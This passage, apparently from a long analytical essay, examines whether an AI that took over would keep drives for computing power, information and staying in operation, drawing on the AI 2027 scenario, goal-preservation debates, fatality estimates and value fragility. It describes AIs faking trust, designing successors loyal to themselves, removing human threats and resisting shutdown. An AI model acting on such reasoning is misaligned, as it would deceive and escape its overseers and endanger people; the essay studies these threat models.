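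However, changes the AI had already made to its goals would remain. Suppose an AI that wanted only paperclips could gain people's trust only by really coming to care about their lives, and its developers could check whether it did. If it made that change and later gained control, it would no longer need anyone's trust, but it would still judge its options by its new goals, so it would not want to turn people into paperclips.

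### An objection about timing

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for protecting goals relies only on means-rationality, because it has to work for an agent with any goal at all. But dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent hasn't failed to take the means to that goal before dropping it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

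Southan defended *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in an online discussion. One example there was a woman called Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She has failed by the standard she held on Monday, but she no longer has that goal when she declines the cake.

A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. According to the critic, if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she won't get one. She needs to keep the goal to finish the wall, just as she needs to keep the paint.

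Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational for people to deprive themselves of something they will need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because someone who abandons a goal no longer has it to fail at. The critic answered that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary step, whether or not she fails as a result. This seems right. If Marian wanted a blue wall but poured away her paint on the first day and died in her sleep, she would never reach the moment of failure, but pouring away the paint would still have been foolish.

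The two sides also have different ideas of what it is to have a goal. Other readers brought this out with an AI that makes paperclips and could change itself to want cakes. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. Alternatively, it can make 10 paperclips on the first day, rewrite itself that night, and then make 20 cakes a day. The better plan depends on how the AI judges the future:

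| How the AI judges the plans | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By paperclips over all ten days | 100 | 10 |
| By paperclips on the first day only | 10 | 10 |
| By whatever it will want on each day | 100 | 190 |

An AI that scores all ten days by the number of paperclips made will protect its paperclip goal. An AI that scores only the first day has no reason to keep or change its goal for later days. An AI that scores each day by the goal it has that day will switch to making cakes, because they are easier to make, and would score even higher by switching to something easier than cakes.

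Southan replied that the argument does not depend on any of these formulas and does not predict what an AI will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that an agent can rationally give the goal up. So even if the argument succeeds, an AI in control of the world might well protect its goals. One participant in the discussion expected useful AIs to judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do, current AIs seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes AIs will resemble those we know. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that would hold even for a completely alien mind.

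The objection applies better to drives than to carefully chosen goals. A hungry person wants to eat now and might gladly take a pill that ended hunger for good, but a parent who wants their children to do well would refuse a pill that removed that desire. If an AI's drive for computing power worked like hunger, pulling it toward spare machines whenever some were within reach, the AI would have little reason to keep the drive. If it instead wanted the whole future to contain as many computers as possible, it would have good reason to keep that desire. Training on tasks that last a few days could produce either kind of motivation.

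### Agent-4 postpones the question

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to think about what it really wants before it has taken over. OpenBrain has asked it to design a successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company, so it needs some idea of what that would involve. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, but it begins knowing little more than people do about how an AI's goals work. Its preferences are a jumble of conflicting rules of thumb. Some may be real goals, while others may be urges it wouldn't endorse on reflection, or strategies it once learned for getting something else.

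Agent-4's drives affect how it approaches the question of which of its preferences are real. While considering this, it thinks about how much it could learn and grow if it could direct all the world's industry and science. It then puts off most of the question and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 must gather power and remove threats so that Agent-4's copies can keep growing and flourishing however they want. A note to *AI 2027* explains that this is not Agent-4's own goal. Agent-4 still has a lot of philosophy and "soul-searching" to do, and expects to be in a better position to achieve its goals once it has worked out what they are.

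This plan is sensible in many ways. An eighteen-year-old who inherits a fortune and doesn't know what to do in life might likewise ask a trustee to invest it, because money will help with whatever she chooses. The same reasoning should make Agent-4 reluctant to do anything irreversible, since it might later regret destroying something it turned out to value. Killing nearly everyone is hard to reconcile with that caution, although in the story the AI keeps brain scans for possible study or revival.

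But an AI that designs its successor can make a temporary goal permanent. Agent-4 wants power because it has not decided what to do with it, while Agent-5's purpose is to keep Agent-4 safe. Agent-4 can therefore turn its own instrumental goal into Agent-5's final goal by design, without the gradual training that produced its own drives.

It is also unclear when Agent-5 would have built enough defences. Suppose each doubling of its defences halves the remaining chance of disaster, which starts at 1%. After ten doublings, the chance is about one in 100,000 and the defences use 1,024 times as many resources. An eleventh doubling would still make Agent-4 slightly safer, so if Agent-5's only instruction were to protect Agent-4, it could always find a reason to add more defences instead of letting Agent-4 use the resources.

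Agent-4 has some protection against this, because Agent-5 is supposed to help it flourish and would be doing that badly if it never released any resources. But Agent-4 would have to finish its soul-searching, and Agent-5, which is far more capable, would have to accept the result. If Agent-4 concluded that it needed much less power than it had, Agent-5 might suspect that an enemy had tampered with Agent-4.

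Agent-4 could also change while it waited. Its copies would spend the equivalent of centuries doing research in a growing network of laboratories. When they examined their goals, they might conclude that they had always wanted research and growth, much as people come to identify with a career they fell into. In the story, the Earth of 2035 still reflects the drives that Agent-4 started with.

The rules that Agent-4 followed only to keep people's trust disappear much sooner. Agent-5 does not care about the company's specification at all. A note compares Agent-4 to an adult who has stopped believing in their childhood religion, and Agent-5 to that person's child, who is raised without it. In this part of the story, redesign removes rules that are no longer useful, while a drive that might be a real goal gains powerful protection.

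In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would build a successor so readily. Gatlen guesses that Agent-4 would have about a 7% chance of making Agent-5 reliably share its values within a month, and a 21% chance of believing it had. If it didn't believe so, Gatlen thinks it would probably sabotage or delay the work, more likely than not by three months or more. These numbers are intuitions, but OpenBrain tried and failed to pass on its values to its AIs, and Agent-4 could fail in the same way. Its drives might then disappear because of a design error, without any AI having decided to give them up.

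An AI that did not postpone the question might endorse its drives, or remove them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do with curiosity. It might also find something new to care about. Kokotajlo points out that people acquire ideologies and moral views that do not come simply from their upbringing, and that AIs might do the same when they reflect. An outside observer would find it very hard to predict which of these would happen, because the AI would be judging each of its existing preferences by the others.

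All this assumes that the AI has lasting preferences. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that today's leading language models have no terminal goal and contain users' goals "as a river contains water". In Estep's view, the people who control AIs protect them, improve them and acquire resources for them. If only people did these things, an AI that gained control would need some reason of its own to start doing them.

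### Millions of years of preparation

Even an AI with no drive for computing power might spend millions of years acquiring it. *Prediction*, an essay on what an uncontrollable AI would do to the Earth, makes the argument with a "squiggle maximiser", an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many copies as possible of some trivial shape:

1. It could turn the Earth into squiggles, but it would get vastly more by using nearly all the matter it could ever reach.
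2. To do that it would need far better technology, and perhaps discoveries that now seem impossible, such as a way to travel faster than light.
3. Another powerful AI with different goals might exist somewhere, and the squiggle maximiser would have to outwit it.
4. Greater intelligence would help with all of this, and computing power would provide it. If the AI made squiggles early, it would be using up resources on a plan that it might soon improve.
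5. It should therefore go on building computers until more of them would lower its chance of making as many squiggles as possible in the time left.

According to the essay, that point might be millions or even billions of years away. The same reasoning would apply to any goal without a deadline, so the Earth would become a giant computer whichever of these goals the AI had. A reader objected that a solid sphere sheds heat poorly, and that the AI would do better to put its computers in orbit around the sun. The author agreed that this might be better in the long run, but it would make little difference to life on Earth.

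*AI 2027* includes a milder version of the argument. Agent-5 is in no hurry to take over, because by settling space a few years late it would lose only a tiny part of what it could reach, whereas a rash move might let humans stop it for good. The same reasoning applies to much longer delays. Suppose each year of delay puts one ten-billionth of the reachable matter out of reach. An AI that spent a million years preparing would then give up 0.01% of it. If the preparation lowered the chance of losing everything to a rival by one percentage point, the benefit would be about a hundred times the loss. The AI could reduce the loss further by sending out machines to claim the matter immediately and deciding later what to make from it.

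If this is right, instrumental goals would shape the future for a very long time, even if the AI never came to value them for their own sake. But the argument depends on the AI being extremely patient and always having something to gain from more computers.

Over such periods, even a small discount rate matters a great deal. Suppose the AI values each year's results 1% less than the previous year's, and can either turn the Earth into squiggles today or wait and turn all the ordinary matter in the visible universe into squiggles at once. The visible universe contains roughly 10²⁸ times as much ordinary matter as the Earth, but the AI should still wait no more than about 6,400 years, because by then it would value the result about 10²⁸ times less. A million-year wait would be worthwhile only if its discount rate were below about 0.006% a year.

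*Prediction* conceded that discounting future gains could weaken the argument, but replied that so large a gain would justify some delay even at a high discount rate. That is true, but at 1% a year it would justify a delay of thousands of years at most, which is too short to reach other large galaxies without travelling faster than light. An AI trained to meet deadlines might be impatient about coding projects but patient about reaching galaxies, so its training does not settle which rate it would use.

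Another reader suggested that an AI with a simple goal, such as existing for as long as possible, would soon learn nearly everything that mattered to it and then just follow a routine. The author answered that the AI could never rule out a hidden rival, so it would always gain a little from being more intelligent. Bostrom's AI, which kept checking its 32 paperclips, has the same problem. A goal that is easy to satisfy will therefore shorten the preparation only if the AI has something better to do with its resources, or if building more computers is dangerous.

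Adding computers might well be dangerous, since the more the AI has, the more likely it is that some of them will malfunction and turn against the rest. One proposed remedy is to check everything and build in spare capacity, which would take still more computers. This makes the AI safer only if the checking removes more risk than the new machines add. If the AI thought it had a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting a rival, and each new datacentre added a one-in-a-million chance of a rebellion, it would be safer to stop building.

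Extra intelligence may also bring smaller and smaller benefits. No amount of it would beat a chess master who started with a large enough advantage. The author replied that an AI could keep improving at some tasks without limit, such as calculating pi or predicting the future. But those improvements can soon become too small to justify the resources they require. If the first doubling of an AI's computers improves its expected result by 1%, and each later doubling improves it by half as much as the last, all the doublings together will never add more than 2%. Each doubling also needs twice as much matter as the one before, so after ten doublings, a ton of new computers would do only about a millionth as much good as at the start. A squiggle maximiser would therefore stop adding computers quite early, unless it could later turn them into squiggles with little waste.

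The AI also would not have to treat every imaginable rival as equally likely. In *AI 2027*, the AI has theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for another fifty million light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. If it trusted that estimate, it could expect no alien rival that set out today to arrive for at least fifty million years. In the meantime, it could pursue its goal and prepare its defences gradually.

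Even very long preparation might take up only a small part of the future. If the AI prepared for ten million years and then pursued its terminal goals for a trillion, preparation would take up about 0.001% of the time. What the AI did during preparation would determine what happened to anything alive on Earth today, but its terminal goals would determine nearly everything afterwards. Instrumental goals would dominate the whole future only if the AI never judged itself ready to stop preparing.

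### One AI or many

An AI with no rivals could give up a drive without the risk that anyone would take advantage. It would still have to keep its own copies from competing with one another, but it could inspect them and correct any that changed. If several AIs shared control, each would have to consider what the others might do. In *AI 2027*, one American company is well ahead of the others. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written in response, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and describes a future in which this continues.

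Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* how competition can destroy what the competitors care about. In his example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. One farmer then switches off his filter and earns $999, while the others earn $699. More farmers do the same, until the lake is as dirty as before.

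Alexander thought that something similar happens wherever competition is intense enough. Competitors who sacrifice other values to get ahead replace those who refuse. Moravec's argument that human and machine minds would converge on one design rests on similar reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to space in the 1990s, arguing that if many groups of colonists race outward, those that put the most into spreading will come to dominate the frontier, whatever the first colonists set out to do.

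The effect can be large even if the difference between competitors is small. For example, two AIs might start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it produces and doubles its resources every year. The other uses a tenth of its output to make art, so it grows by 90% a year. After 45 years the first AI has ten times as much as the second, and after 90 years a hundred times as much, so it would probably win if they ever fought.

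Competition of this kind rewards expansion, but an AI could expand without valuing expansion for its own sake, like the patient paperclip maximiser. If the competition never ended, an AI that put off making art until afterwards would never make any. Competition would favour a drive for resources over curiosity, because an AI that studied things of no practical use would fall behind. An AI could also compete successfully without valuing the survival of individual copies, as long as it protected its lineage.

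The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has suggested that natural selection might give AIs instrumental dispositions. Estep sees some merit in the idea but points out that natural selection usually works on large, varied populations that reproduce and die, and that AIs seem to lack much of this. After a takeover, AIs spread over many star systems could develop such populations, but they could also prevent it. Animals pass on their traits with random changes, whereas a computer can check that a copy is exact. If every AI copied its goals perfectly, competition could favour some of the original goals over others, but no new ones would appear.

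The fish farmers could also solve their problem by agreeing that everyone must run a filter and paying someone to enforce the rule. Each would then earn almost $700 instead of nothing. Some people expect AIs to reach similar agreements. Fighting is risky and wasteful, so AIs with different goals would often do better by trading and respecting one another's property. Even a very powerful AI might be overtaken by newer ones, which would give it a reason to support laws that protect whoever falls behind. Under such laws, the AI that made art would keep what it owned, though its share of the universe would shrink.

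*Prediction* argues that this could not last. Trade works among people because they have different skills and cannot increase their mental capacity much. A more powerful AI could learn any skill a rival had, so it would gain nothing by leaving the rival any computers. It would use its lead to take more computing power, which would increase its lead, until only one AI remained.

This leaves out what both sides could lose by fighting. Gatlen gives the example of Agent-5 and its Chinese rival. Suppose a war would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of winning and the rival a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both would be destroyed. If they instead agreed to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survived and a 20% chance that the rival did, each would double its chance of surviving. An AI that disliked gambling might prefer to split the world's resources 80/20.

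Gatlen is not confident that the two AIs could carry out such an agreement. The weaker AI might not be able to tell whether the stronger one was cheating, and no third party would be powerful enough to enforce the result. To get around this, *AI 2027* proposes that both sides gradually install the joint AI that will replace them. Cheating then becomes more dangerous as the work goes on, because a side that breaks the agreement when the installation is 30% complete has to fight the new AI on 30% of its own machines as well as everything the other side has.

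The new AI would also need to know what both sides wanted. Gatlen estimates a 90% chance that extracting Agent-5's values accurately would take more than a year. AIs in a hurry might therefore write down only what was easy to specify, such as how much matter and energy each side would get, and decide later what those resources were for. A peace treaty could then preserve a concern with resources, much as Agent-4's design for its successor could.

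If the AIs did end the competition, they would be in a similar position to a single AI and could give up drives they didn't endorse. Alexander hoped for something similar. He thought only a power strong enough to stop everyone else from competing could protect the things competition destroys, and he wanted that power to share human values.

### Which drives would last

The AI trained on long coding and research tasks might take control with its three habits turned into drives, or it might still treat them as means. The most likely results differ for each habit:

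| Condition | Computing power | Information | Staying in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI counts the drive among its real goals and protects them | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |
| It sees the drive as an urge it doesn't endorse, and can edit itself | Remains only as a means | Calculation replaces curiosity | Remains only as a means |
| It postpones the question and builds a guardian | Grows, perhaps forever | Lasts at least until the AI reflects | Lasts, as the guardian's main task |
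| It wants all three only as means, and is very patient | May grow for millions of years | Lasts while discoveries could change its plans | Lasts until its goals no longer need it |
| It wants all three only as means, and is impatient or has better uses for its resources | Levels off early | Fades early | Lasts while it has work to do |
| Many AIs compete without enforceable rules | Competition favours it, as a means or an end | Lasts only where it helps an AI compete | Lineages protect themselves, though single copies may not |
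| Many AIs keep to enforceable agreements | Lasts in AIs that endorse it, within their share | Lasts in AIs that endorse it | Lasts, with less need for defences |

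## How much a future shaped by these drives would be worth

An AI that kept its drives for computing power, information and continued operation might fill the galaxy with data centres and laboratories. Two people could agree on every detail of this future and still disagree about its worth. One might care about whether the people alive today would survive, and the other about whether anything in the laboratories would be conscious and whether its experiences would be good. These questions can have different answers, since the AI could leave every human alive on Earth and fill everywhere else with machines that felt nothing, or it could kill everyone and then create trillions of minds, whose lives might be delightful or miserable. The future's worth also depends on whose values we use to judge it, since either outcome might be excellent by the AI's own values.

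### Whether people alive today would survive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that about half of the people then alive would die if misaligned AIs took over. Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. Extinction here means the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Death includes having one's brain scanned and run as a copy, or being rewired to approve of the AI, if the person would not have accepted this on reflection. So the people whose brains are scanned in *AI 2027* would probably count as dead, even if the AI later ran the scans.

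About 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk come from industrial growth, which could boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. Like Lifland, Greenblatt argues that very slight concern for people might be enough to save them, because keeping them alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least that much reason to spare them, either because it cared or because someone else with power, such as aliens, would reward it. But the AI might be too impatient or disorganised to act on such a slight reason, so the chance that it has one and that this is enough to save people falls to about 70%. The rest of the extinction risk is split about evenly between AIs that kill people to gain or keep power and AIs that actively want to kill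 them.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise thinks the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than 99%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either fairly few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than wait for factories to kill them by accident.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that the AI would have even a slight reason to spare people, and illustrated what such a reason might look like. Suppose the AI counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and a star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. But the AI could reach a few billion galaxies, and if each had 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total would be hundreds of millions of stars. This AI would kill everyone to avoid a delay that lost it that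 many stars. For the AI to accept such a delay and spare people, its concern for them would have to be enormous by ordinary standards, even if it were a tiny share of the AI's values.

### The argument for value fragility

Even if everyone survived, they might have one planet in a universe that the AI used for something else. Value fragility is mainly about the rest of that universe. In the full statement of the thesis, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, human morals and the standards by which people improve them. He would welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks such a future would come about only if something in charge wanted it.

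Yudkowsky's examples each remove one human value and keep the rest. Besides the mind without boredom, he imagines a mind that wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it really has, so it would just produce the feelings. Another mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He wasn't sure such a mind was possible. This mind is the most similar of his examples to the AI whose laboratories cover the Earth at the end of *AI 2027*.

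The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a more general argument for the thesis. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone optimises for it:

1. Two slightly different sets of values can agree about nearly all ordinary choices.
2. A very powerful AI chooses from a vastly larger range of possible futures, most of them unlike anything that people have had to judge.
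3. In that larger range the two sets of values may stop agreeing, so the fact that a future is the best possible by the AI's values is no evidence that it is good by ours.
4. We should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

As Carlsmith says, this is not airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A small example shows how much depends on that. Suppose that people judge a future by multiplying the amount of discovery in it by the amount of enjoyment, and that there are 100 units of resources to divide between the two. The AI divides them according to its own values:

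| What the AI values | Discovery | Enjoyment | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery times enjoyment, as people do | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| The same, with somewhat more weight on discovery | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Discovery plus enjoyment, with slightly more weight on discovery | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI in the second row has slightly wrong values and loses 4% of what people could have had. The AI in the third row also cares about both discovery and enjoyment, but it adds them where people multiply them. It values a unit of discovery slightly more than a unit of enjoyment, so it spends everything on discovery. Small differences in values can therefore be harmless or ruinous, and we can't tell which by counting the values an AI shares with us.

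MacAskill (2025) also treats value as a product of several factors when he argues in *Better Futures* that a near-best future is fragile. If there were six factors and the future reached 80% of the best possible level on each, it would be worth only about 26% of the best. That would be a great loss, but still far better than a future worth nothing. In Yudkowsky's examples, the future is worth nothing because one factor is zero. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that his examples are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different.

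### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the AI optimising extremely hard, which even a very intelligent AI might not do. The standard example, a paperclip maximiser, wants only one kind of thing, values the billionth galaxy as much as the first, and values a paperclip in the distant future as much as one today. An equally intelligent AI could have none of these features. For instance, if it could get 99% of what it wanted from a single solar system, it would have much less to gain from the rest of the universe.

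Paperclips are also very different from what people value. A better example of a slight difference would be an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly distorted idea of each. It might behave well in a very wide range of situations, and it is unclear how much power it would need before the distortions ruined everything.

Such an AI might also correct its distortions if it thought about them for long enough. Value fragility doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what happens when an AI optimises for the wrong values, and minds with different starting points could still arrive at the same values. Yudkowsky doubts that they would, because an AI with a false belief can learn from its failed predictions, but nothing comparable happens when it has a bad goal.

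The argument isn't specific to AI, so it should also apply between people. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living in machines that gave them wonderful but illusory experiences. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would have lost nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two may give to the same charities, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure could each regard the other's universe as a waste. If we followed this reasoning all the way, we couldn't even trust our future selves, since reading a book might slightly change our values.

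Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, something weakens the argument when it is applied to humans. It might be our shared bodies and upbringing, which an AI would lack, or something that also applies to some AIs, such as having many values that are each fairly easy to satisfy.

### An AI with many drives

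Training on long coding and research tasks would be unlikely to produce an AI that maximised one simple quantity. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) lists drives that automated tasks might reward, including a strong desire to solve hard problems, a liking for well-organised code and a dislike of seeing a clock that shows the project running late. It warns that AIs with these drives might use the future for something mostly worthless to people. But it also predicts that companies will give such AIs some training in being helpful, harmless and honest. With that mixture of drives, the AIs might waste large parts of the future but still create a great deal of value.

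Having many drives doesn't make the future more valuable if none of them is for anything people value. An AI with 200 alien goals might fill the universe with 200 kinds of worthless objects. If one of the drives is for something good, the future's value depends partly on that drive's share of the resources. The drive that takes the most resources to satisfy will tend to get the largest share, and it can crowd out the others even if it isn't the AI's strongest.

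Suppose the AI wants a kind and flourishing civilisation to exist but is satisfied with one galaxy of it, and also wants unlimited computers. The civilisation gets one galaxy out of a few billion, and the rest are used for computers. Someone who thinks that twice as many good lives are always twice as good will conclude that more than 99.9999999% of the possible value is gone. Someone who thinks that a second flourishing galaxy adds little to the first will conclude that the future is nearly as good as it could be. They agree about what the AI wants, what it will do and what makes a life good, but disagree about how much value more good lives add.

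Sharing control among several AIs wouldn't clearly help either. If each took part of the universe and used it as it liked, one region might be filled with paperclips and another with staples. Many people feel that a balance of power would produce something healthier, perhaps because the AIs would have to adapt to one another as living things do in an ecosystem. They may be right, but so far this is more an intuition than an argument. We would still need a reason to think the result would be good by the standards of people who have no share of the power.

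### Whether anyone would be there

In *Losing the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that ten thousand years from now, machines have enclosed every star within ten thousand light years to harvest its energy. Nobody is happy about this in their scenario, and there may not be anyone capable of happiness.

They argue that the main reason to expect a feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. If a feature is merely useful, an AI will drop it when it finds a better way to do the same job. Their best guess is that consciousness is not necessary for efficient thought. The chess computer Deep Blue chose moves by estimating its chances of winning, and giving it pleasure and pain instead would not have made it play better. They suggest that pleasure and pain in humans are signals to repeat or avoid something, left over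 from an older learning system to which evolution later added deliberation. They see no reason for the most efficient possible mind to have this structure.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that in the 2000s, some enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, since nothing else had been shown to work. Other methods later worked, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most things human minds do can also be done in other ways.

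An AI that was not conscious would probably have no reason to become conscious, and a conscious AI might remove its consciousness if that served its goals. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI would replace its curiosity with calculation, and has the same exception: an AI that valued its experiences for their own sake would have a reason to keep them. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though they wouldn't be shocked if it did. Pleasure and consciousness may be rough solutions to problems that many kinds of mind face, which would make them more likely to appear in an AI than a sense of humour.

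These figures concern what an AI would value. An AI that didn't value consciousness could still fill its data centres with conscious workers if conscious minds did the work best. So the chance that the future would contain experiences could be higher than the chance that the AI cared about them.

In one thought experiment, a machine takes random actions and resets time, over and over, until the universe ends up full of paperclips. From the outside, it would seem to outwit every opponent and overcome every obstacle, although it never had a thought. This shows that reaching a difficult goal doesn't logically require a conscious mind. The thought experiment is weaker evidence about real AIs, which can't reset time and have to succeed by modelling the world and, often, themselves.

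Other evidence suggests that AIs could be conscious. Many people think that octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness probably evolved at least twice, which would be surprising if it depended on a rare accident. Most scientific theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and AIs might process information in a similar way. But octopuses and humans both evolved as animals that had to find food and avoid injury, so the comparison can't show that a mind built for research would be conscious too.

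*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* explains robust agency as the ability to pursue goals through certain mental states and processes, and notes that on many moral theories this might be enough to make an AI matter morally. An AI with lasting drives would be a strong candidate for robust agency. Someone who thinks such agency is enough could therefore think that Agent-4's wishes mattered even if it had never felt anything.

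### Whether an unaligned civilisation could be good

Some people argue that if unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences, were conscious, a universe full of them might be about as good as one that humans controlled. The clearest argument for this starts from total utilitarianism, the view that a future's value is the total well-being in it, no matter whose it is. A conscious AI might get satisfaction from making paperclips, and on this view that would count just as much as a person's satisfaction in owning a luxury watch.

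Another part of the argument is that humans might not create much well-being. Few people are utilitarians. When humans bring huge numbers of other conscious creatures into existence, they usually do it to eat them. Most people also want to preserve wild nature, even though animals suffer in it and the land could hold computers that supported far more minds. Whether humans or unaligned AIs were in control, the number of conscious AIs might depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to use than AIs that weren't conscious. AIs that had learned from human writing might also share many human ideas about what matters. One proponent of this argument concludes that preventing AIs from becoming unaligned may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, but thinks it is clearly valuable for anyone who cares about the people alive today or the survival of the human species.

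Critics reply that most of the future's value might come from the few who deliberately use their resources to create the best lives they can, because deliberate effort can do far more good than ordinary consumption does as a side effect. Suppose 99% of resources go to ordinary consumption and 1% to creating good lives, and each unit spent on good lives produces 10,000 times as much well-being as a unit of ordinary consumption. The 1% then accounts for more than 99% of the total well-being. On this view, the comparison depends on whether humans or AIs would devote more resources to creating good lives. One critic expects many thoughtful people to reach broadly similar values after reflection, and AIs to have complicated and rather specific goals left over from training.

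The utilitarian answered that an AI that made itself intensely happy for selfish reasons would add as much well-being as one that made others happy. That is true of each AI, but the total also depends on how many there are. The critic pointed out that selfish agents have no particular reason to create more agents, and that ten billion of them could enjoy themselves without using much of a galaxy.

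Another critic offered a calculation. Suppose a million possible sets of values fit human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and would give each an equal share of the future, so yours would get a thousandth. If an unaligned AI held some number of the million sets chosen at random, your expected share would be a millionth, which makes human control a thousand times better for you. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the AI's values are random, so the calculation mainly restates the disagreement about what training teaches. If the AI had learned its values from human writing, and they all came from the 1,000 sets that humans hold, your expected share would be a thousandth under the AI too.

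Under total utilitarianism, an unaligned future could also be worse than an empty universe. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be one of the simplest ways to do so. An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain or fear, if this made them work well. Very intelligent minds might not need such crude signals, since they could work out what to avoid. But nobody knows whether this is true, and some people who give extra weight to suffering expect a future controlled by a misaligned AI to be worse than an empty universe.

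### Being good and wanting good things

"When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018) distinguishes between whether an AI matters morally and whether it would do anything good with the universe. It might be wrong to mistreat an AI that would do nothing good, so sympathy for an AI is not a reason to be happy with whatever it chooses to do. People who expect to like the results often think of AIs as humanity's children. The essay argues that it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit or some distorted version of it. An AI with the drives of a zealous engineer seems closer to the corporation. It might also be very good at appearing sympathetic, which would make people reluctant to compare it to one.

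The essay nevertheless argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, largely by appeal to the golden rule. Suppose we simulated the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation, checked that this civilisation would be generous to others in our position, and then gave it control of our world. If every civilisation in danger did the same, each would give up its own world and gain someone else's, which would be better for all of them than a 10% risk of extinction. The thought experiment suggests that successors could be worth having even if they had not inherited their values from us, though it is not meant as a practical plan. However, the simulated civilisation would have evolved much as we did, so the argument is weaker for an AI whose character came from coding tasks.

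Even then, its author would much rather build an aligned AI, because people could take their time deciding whether to hand the universe to some other kind of mind, which they could not undo.

### Numbers for the worth of the future

In the same essay, an AI counts as a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9, so the successor species that someone valued at 70% of a human future would not qualify. For unaligned AIs in general, the author guessed that letting them flourish would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, and thought that further reflection might move this estimate to zero or above 90%.

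One researcher compared possible futures with a universe run according to that researcher's own values after reflection. The researcher estimated that a future under human control would be worth about two-thirds as much as that universe, and one under misaligned AIs about a ninth, so the AIs' future would be worth about a sixth of the human one. A more pessimistic researcher gave a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would leave a universe with hardly any conscious experience, and a 10% chance that the result would be good on balance.

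None of these people derived their numbers from data. Averaging the numbers would make little sense because the 70% applies only if the AIs turn out to be a successor species, the 25% covers good and bad cases together, and the figure of a ninth depends on whose values are the standard.

Forethought compares an AI takeover with a takeover by a person who uses AI to seize power, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. People who seize power are often unusually selfish, and some are cruel or vengeful, which AIs have less reason to be. An AI that took over would not be typical either, because its training to accept human control would have failed. Its training in good values might have failed too, or it might have worked, and the AI might have taken over because it was confident it would run the world well. Someone could accept all this and still think the AI's future would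 be a small fraction as good as one that people had chosen together.

### Laboratories, data centres and stored resources

Suppose that the AI trained on long coding and research tasks has turned its three habits into drives and taken over. It builds laboratories to learn things, data centres to think with, and huge stores of energy and spare machines to keep itself running. What people would count as valuable in this future depends on their moral views:

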